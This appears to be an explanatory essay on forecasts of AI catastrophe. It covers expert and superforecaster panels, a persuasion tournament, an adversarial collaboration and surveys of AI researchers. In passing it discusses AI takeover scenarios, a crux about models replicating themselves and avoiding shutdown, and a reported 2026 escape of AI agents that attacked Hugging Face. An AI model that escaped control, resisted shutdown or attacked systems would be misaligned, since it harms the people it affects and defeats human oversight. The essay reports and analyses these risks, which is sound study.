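In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity dead within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, as well as an overall forecast with no scenario attached. The overall forecast appears in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

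| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Experts forecast a risk of catastrophe five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress by 2050 and by 2100, and about twelve times as high by 2030. Their overall forecast of 5% happens to match Carlsmith's original estimate, but his was for the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070, which could happen without any deaths.

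The 2% in the slow row probably includes some risk from AI that arrives after 2030, when the scenario stops, so it doesn't measure the danger in a world that never gets superhuman AI. In Wave 8, held in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050.

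In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, which Carlsmith also expected and Soares doubted. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such a disaster does happen, experts and superforecasters think there is an even chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

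Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The suspension is still some evidence that a government will act before a disaster happens, though it is much weaker than the sort of rule that would prevent a catastrophe.

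The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, and calculated what share of the total risk each panelist attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others disagreed and considered the non-AI dangers substantial. Part of the disagreement must be about how to classify catastrophes. If terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus, one panelist may record an AI catastrophe and another a pandemic, even though they expect the same events.

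With rapid progress, the median expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. The overall forecasts, 10% from any cause and 5% from AI, leave the same remainder. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but these forecasts show no sign that panelists expect very capable AI to make the world much safer from wars and pandemics. People who want to speed up AI because they expect it to greatly reduce these risks disagree with the panel.

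These are all conditional forecasts, so the earlier warning about causation applies to them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a possible remedy, which is to add suspected common causes, such as an arms race, to the condition one at a time and see whether the difference remains. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a human panel, but an AI model could forecast them all. Checking the forecasts is harder because only one course of history can be observed. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

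The institute publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophe beside the panel's. In September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for the two later dates were more than twice as high as the experts'. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting benchmark that July, but that benchmark can't show whether people or models are good at forecasting the end of the century. Alexander also reports that in tests the institute ran about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

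### The benefits in the same futures

Forecasting only the dangers would make slow progress look better in every way. In Wave 10, held in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel what people stood to gain. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results.

| Median expert forecast | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
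|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Panelists also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10% or more. They forecast about 6% for developing economies, roughly the same as those countries' growth rate in the 2000s. Some feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poorer countries could no longer use it to catch up, as they usually have.

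Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because people die of them mainly as a result of poverty and poor health systems. Panelists also worried that the rich would get most of the gains in life expectancy. Hardly any expected people to feel much better about their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their own lives at 5.44 on average in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Several panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed the score.

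The panel forecasts both a life expectancy of 95 and a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. These forecasts are compatible because a median describes the middle of the range of possible outcomes, and a disaster with a 10% chance lies well outside the middle. A reader who saw only the Wave 10 medians would not know that the panel had considered any tail risk.

A crude calculation can compare the gains and dangers of rapid progress. Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the extra risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would take about 56 years to save as many lives. The calculation leaves out other diseases, economic growth and the people who would never be born after a catastrophe, and it assumes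 that the speed of progress causes the entire difference in risk. It still shows that neither the gains nor the dangers are small enough to ignore.

### Weighting the two futures

Someone who accepts the panel's figures for 2100 can put them into the basic formula and supply their own probability that progress will be rapid:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

| Probability of rapid progress | From the rapid future | From the slow future | Total |
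|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |

If rapid progress has a 10% probability, most of the risk comes from the slow future, because it is so much more likely. The two futures contribute equally when the probability of rapid progress is one in six. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow still has to accept a 2% risk of catastrophe, or explain why the panel's figure for that future is too high.

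The example is only an illustration, partly because medians don't combine this way. Suppose all three members of a panel think slow and rapid progress are equally likely.

| | Danger if slow | Danger if rapid | Own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Ben | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Median** | **2%** | **10%** | **10%** |

Putting the medians of the first two columns into the formula gives 6%, but the median of the three people's own estimates is 10%. Of the two column medians, the 2% is Ana's answer and the 10% is Carla's, so the 6% combines two answers that no single panelist gave. Averages would combine correctly here, since all three give the two futures the same weight, but one very high estimate can raise an average a lot.

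The formula also leaves out the moderate scenario, which many people would consider the most likely of the three. Someone might give it a 50% chance and a 4% risk of catastrophe, and split the remaining probability evenly between the slow and rapid scenarios. The total risk would then be 0.5% + 2% + 2.5% = 5%, the same as the panel's overall forecast. Many other combinations would also total 5%, so the match is not evidence for these particular numbers.

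We can see how much these problems matter by solving the two-future formula for the weight on rapid progress. If the panel's overall forecasts were weighted averages of its slow and rapid forecasts, that weight would have to be 24% to produce the figure for 2030, 25% for 2050 and 37.5% for 2100. But the scenarios all describe the end of 2030, so the weight should be the same for all three dates.

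### What the "23% chance" of rapid progress measured

The obvious input to the formula is the panel's own probability of rapid progress, but the institute did not ask for it. It asked the experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario when surveyed at the end of 2030. For a short while the institute seemed to have published this probability, because the LEAP report of November 2025 stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

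*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, showed that a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of their colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, should have answered 23%. So should one who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance and that everyone would judge correctly whether it had come. People also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, that nine in ten colleagues would recognise it, and that one in ten would choose "rapid" even if it hadn't come. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%.

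Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question came with several pages of scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering as though it asked for a simple probability. Panelists may therefore have answered different questions, so it is unclear what the 23% means.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something definite to score. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. Karger also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this and proposed asking both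 kinds of question, which seems right, because the institute could then have scored the forecasts and still given most readers the direct answer they wanted.

Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first noticing the error, also complained that the "slow" scenario is already very ambitious. It has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard gave the scenario less than one chance in a thousand. Since panelists had nothing slower to choose, the wording may have led them to expect more progress than they would have predicted unprompted. However, the institute told them to pick whichever scenario fitted best overall, so "slow" also covers any world in which AI falls short of the description. The panel's 2% could therefore be the danger in a world where AI is a capable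 assistant or in one where it hardly improves, and different panelists may have pictured different worlds.

The complaint is still reasonable about robots, but events since then have weakened it for research, where the slow scenario has AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030.

### The panel's record so far

In August and September 2025 the institute asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Only one had been solved by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

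On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is a library of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that maintain the checking software and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September.

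The forecasting question may not resolve for some time. It requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution. A majority of five expert mathematicians must then agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The Clay Institute has called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). LEAP's rules don't mention the prize money, so the question could resolve "yes" before the prize is paid.

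An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. But panelists who gave 50% for 2030 thought this outcome five times as likely as those who gave 10%, so their judgement about the speed of progress now deserves five times as much credit, relative to the other group, as it did before. The low forecasters' written reasons also look worse than their numbers. Many thought that such problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond the current kind of AI, and several wanted entirely new architectures. But others were thinking mainly of the rule that at least two years must pass before the Clay Institute awards a prize, so their low numbers partly reflected how long the award would take.

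The panel made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared LEAP forecasts, including his own as a panelist, with results as of October 2026. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, but it scored 94% in September 2026. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and a hard programming benchmark were more optimistic than most, but still much too slow. He thinks mostly just the heads of AI companies overestimated progress, and not by much.

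Forecasts for long software tasks showed the same pattern more quickly. The institute asked about METR's time-horizon benchmark, using the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd judged that his forecast of six hours by December was on track.

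The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year from METR's May figure, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' date now looks a little late and the experts' date very late.

These misses are correlated because mathematics, programming and long software tasks all improved with the same models. A panelist who misjudged the general speed of progress would get all of them wrong. The problem persisted in the summer of 2026, when, Alexander reports, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. LEAP's experts have raised their forecasts, but slowly. Their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, on a ten-point scale where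 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity and 9 for one as important as agriculture.

The obvious response is to give the rapid future more weight. Raising its probability from 10% to 50% in the worked example would raise the total risk from 2.8% to 6%. But having underestimated AI's capabilities would not be a reason to change the 10% risk in the rapid future or the 2% in the slow one, because those depend on how AI affects the world, and the same people were fairly good at predicting its economic effects. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

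Accurate forecasts about employment are weak evidence that a forecaster is right about mass death, and nobody has a track record of forecasting mass death. General forecasting skill doesn't settle whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters from the institute's 2022 tournament did equally well on 38 near-term questions. Cybercrime should provide an earlier test of the panel's judgement about harm. Victims reported almost $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion.

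## An eight-week attempt to resolve the disagreement between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Before it set up its monthly panel, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams, read each other's reasoning and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

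Neither group persuaded the other of much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was widest for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

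In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. Others complained that team discussions had dwindled and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. The institute designed a smaller, much more intensive study to test whether the critics were right.

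### Twenty-two people and one question

The new study, which ran through April and May 2023, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design the inquiry together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. The organisers began their search with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

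This selection gave both sides capable advocates, but it left out people with moderate views. People who hold strong views may be harder to persuade than most, so the study can't show how an undecided expert would respond to eight weeks of argument.

The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

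The forecasters were debating a narrower event than the existential catastrophe discussed in earlier sections. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled permanently over billions of comfortable people wouldn't count. The most pessimistic participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

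| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Since that happened outside the discussions, the discussions account for only part of an already small change.

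The groups also disagreed about disasters with many survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Sceptics often argued that killing the last few people in remote places would be very hard, but this argument explains only a small part of the gap.

The results counted against the critics' theory about lack of engagement. At the end, participants wrote the best arguments for each side, and their versions of the opposing case closely matched what the other side had written. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought too many things had to go wrong at once, and that nobody had shown the danger outside of theory. Sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why competition might make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate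 evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can recite an argument without seeing why anybody finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### How to score a crux

Another possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should be able to name an event that would settle much of the argument. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. All but one of these questions would have an answer by about 2030.

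For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers could then use the basic formula to calculate the risk if the answer was no, with "yes" and "no" replacing the two futures and the participant's current risk estimate as the total.

The study illustrates an excellent crux with an invented example. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether or not the boom happens, they will agree almost completely once 2030 comes.

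The best real question was much weaker. It was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The researchers ranked all 121 possible pairs of participants by how much this question would narrow their disagreement. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both pseudonyms), were in the middle of that ranking.

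| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability for the finding. They took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which works out at about 22%. So the expected gap is

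0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or about one point less than now. The study reports that 5.35% of the disagreement would disappear, slightly more than this sum implies, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to changes near zero. On either measure, the best crux leaves about 95% of the disagreement in place.

The expected gap shrinks slightly because the evaluators will probably find no dangerous abilities and Yael would then worry a little less, not because she and Blake would move towards each other. If the evaluators did find those abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react, so they would end up further apart. In percentage points, the whole improvement comes from using a compromise probability of the finding that is lower than Yael's own. If she and Blake had agreed on that probability, their expected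 gap would have stayed at 22.7 points.

Results varied a lot between pairs. For Flint and Riley, another pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement. The researchers also scored each question separately, and several surprising answers together might reduce disagreement more than any single one.

The sceptics' scores were bound to be low for a reason that has nothing to do with stubbornness. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%. A small expected change can still hide a large reaction to an unlikely event, as the groups' median forecasts show:

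| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
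| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The evaluators' finding would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. It would not change the median concerned participant's level of worry, because the concerned group was split. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that somebody had caught the problem in time.

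Each group would change its estimates most if people it already trusted changed their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't adjust their estimates at all, and one said that if those researchers hadn't convinced him already, he saw no reason to follow them later. This need not be tribal, since people who think an expert reasons badly will also expect that expert to change position for bad reasons. A well-publicised change of mind on one side may therefore have no effect on the other side's estimates.

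Faster American growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI are popular subjects of debate, but none of them would have changed the median estimate in either group. Participants also disagreed about the effect of a much larger boom. Ten thought a year of more than 15% world growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make it less likely. Pessimists and optimists about AI often argue over whether such growth will happen, but agreeing on that would not settle whether it raises or lowers the risk.

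None of these conditional forecasts is very reliable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the later one larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe given these disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after an hour. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates only slightly, yet a few changed theirs substantially during the study because politicians had begun to take notice.

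### Agreement about the long run

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI", which outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, would exist by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88%. In terms of the basic formula, the groups nearly agree on the chance that powerful AI arrives but disagree about the danger if it does. If all the risk comes from powerful AI, their estimates imply that this danger is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned.

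However, the sceptics expected powerful AI to have much smaller effects. Some thought that the last few per cent of tasks would need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars, or that robots would improve more slowly than software. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

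A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The resulting list of harms caused by AI included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Probability of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
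| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians, so the periods don't add up to the total. The 40% and 30% show that most of these sceptics don't regard advanced AI as safe, but much of the agreement comes from counting a wider list of harms. By 2100, the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics' if only an existential catastrophe counts, and less than five times if the other harms count too. The estimates are closer still over a thousand years, but nobody has a record of forecasting over such a long period.

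Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has much more reason to wait before acting than someone who expects it before 2100, because later generations may understand it better. Even so, several sceptics considered their own risk estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

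### Different ideas of what is normal

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement isn't specifically about AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions about it usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a cleverer species arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside machines much smarter than themselves.

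This difference affects how people use the multiplication from the earlier sections. One concerned participant observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die, which gives a low risk. The concerned, like Soares in his reply to Carlsmith, multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which gives a high risk. Neither calculation can settle which list to start from, because that depends on whether survival or disaster is the normal result of building such machines, which the two groups already disagreed about.

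The groups also put different weight on theory. A concerned participant might accept a multi-step argument that AI will seek power, whereas many sceptics wanted to see a real system do it. The sceptics' position is dangerous if the first clear demonstration is also the catastrophe. But it has some historical support, since plenty of plausible theories about new technology have turned out to be wrong.

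Worldview is the least tested of the explanations. The researchers inferred it from what participants wrote and didn't measure it separately, so it is partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. They mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. The sceptics answered emails and met deadlines more reliably, which may hint at a difference in conscientiousness, but there were only 22 participants.

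### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the 2022 forecasts with the first 38 known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The median superforecaster had expected a gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

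Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

The sceptics' tendency to expect little change would have worked well on most questions, partly because many were about rare events that didn't occur. But it failed badly on AI, which the concerned group had said would be different. That failure should make sceptics less confident that centuries will separate powerful AI from AI that runs the world. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would kill anyone, and the institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of existential risk.

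At least one of the 33 quick questions from 2023 now seems to have an answer. Forecasters estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems or one of the open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900. Two results from the previous section appear to qualify. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November has passed independent checks, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported. Under the rules, a panel decides whether AI supplied the key pieces. The sceptics had put the chance of a yes at 20%, and the concerned group had put it at 10%.

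The answer should do very little to resolve their disagreement. In 2023, the median estimate of existential risk if AI solved such a problem was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, the same as each group's final estimate in the study. The escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face in 2026 are closer to what the sceptics said would worry them. That incident by itself would not be enough for a yes to the METR question, because evaluators would also have to conclude that AI could plan its own replication, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

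## Why surveys of AI researchers give different pictures

The organisers of the adversarial collaboration picked its 22 participants because they disagreed. Larger surveys try to find out what AI researchers in general think, but their results seem to contradict each other. In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) gives the opposite impression.

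The 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace founded, of 2,778 researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a journal. The 3% comes from University College London (UCL), where O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues put an open question to thousands of published AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

Three smaller surveys make the picture less clear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security polled attendees at the meeting, which is for people who lead work on AI safety and on other threats to humanity. Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree.

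| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Harm that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors, October 2023 (1,321 answered this question) | How likely are future AI advances to cause this harm? | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors, June–July 2024 (3,718 answered this question) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Whatever the respondent chose | 3.4% of answers were about existential risk |
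| Field | 111 AI experts, published 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned? | "Catastrophic risks" | 78% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | How likely is each of 24 AI risks to do this much harm within five years, without new safeguards? | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Summit poll | 59 attendees, February 2026 | How likely is this by 2100, from any cause? | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 25%, mean 34% |

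### Likelihood and worry

Surveys of AI researchers can give different pictures because they ask different questions. Suppose that a hundred researchers each see a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction, but 97 of them worry more about something they can already see, such as fake videos or lost jobs. If a survey asks how likely extinction is, the median answer is 5%. If it asks what worries them most, 3% say extinction. Newspapers could accurately report either that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or that hardly any researcher worries about it most. The two results are consistent because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of respondents.

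In the UCL survey, 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their biggest worry. The survey can't show whether the other 97% thought extinction was impossible or ranked it second. People's biggest worry is often something near and familiar, even when they also take a tail risk seriously. The headline "Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse" is therefore wrong to leave out the word "most". Karanam makes a similar mistake in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

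The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam did most of the coding by hand, and the team assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI became more capable. The team counted that under "disempowerment" (1.0% of answers) rather than existential risk, although AI Impacts' question included disempowerment. Another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, together they make up 8.4% of answers and would rank fourth, behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation. Existential risk alone doesn't reach the top ten.

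Other categories can be merged too. Karanam combines malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and finds at least one of them in nearly a quarter of the answers. Many of those answers didn't describe a particular use, so someone afraid of an AI-designed plague and someone afraid of online harassment could both fall under "malicious use".

The UCL result is a reason to doubt that AI Impacts' 5% figure reflects a settled belief, though it isn't evidence that the danger is small. If researchers really felt that everyone had a 5% chance of dying within their children's lifetimes, we might expect more than 3% to mention it. Some of AI Impacts' respondents may have been thinking of a distant future, since the question had no deadline. Others may have come up with a number only because they were asked for one.

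The UCL team's data is also older than its March 2026 paper. The team collected answers in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Tech Brew (2025) reported on the findings in April 2025.

The same survey found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. Researchers in the 87% could still be seriously concerned about an unlikely catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,352 scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

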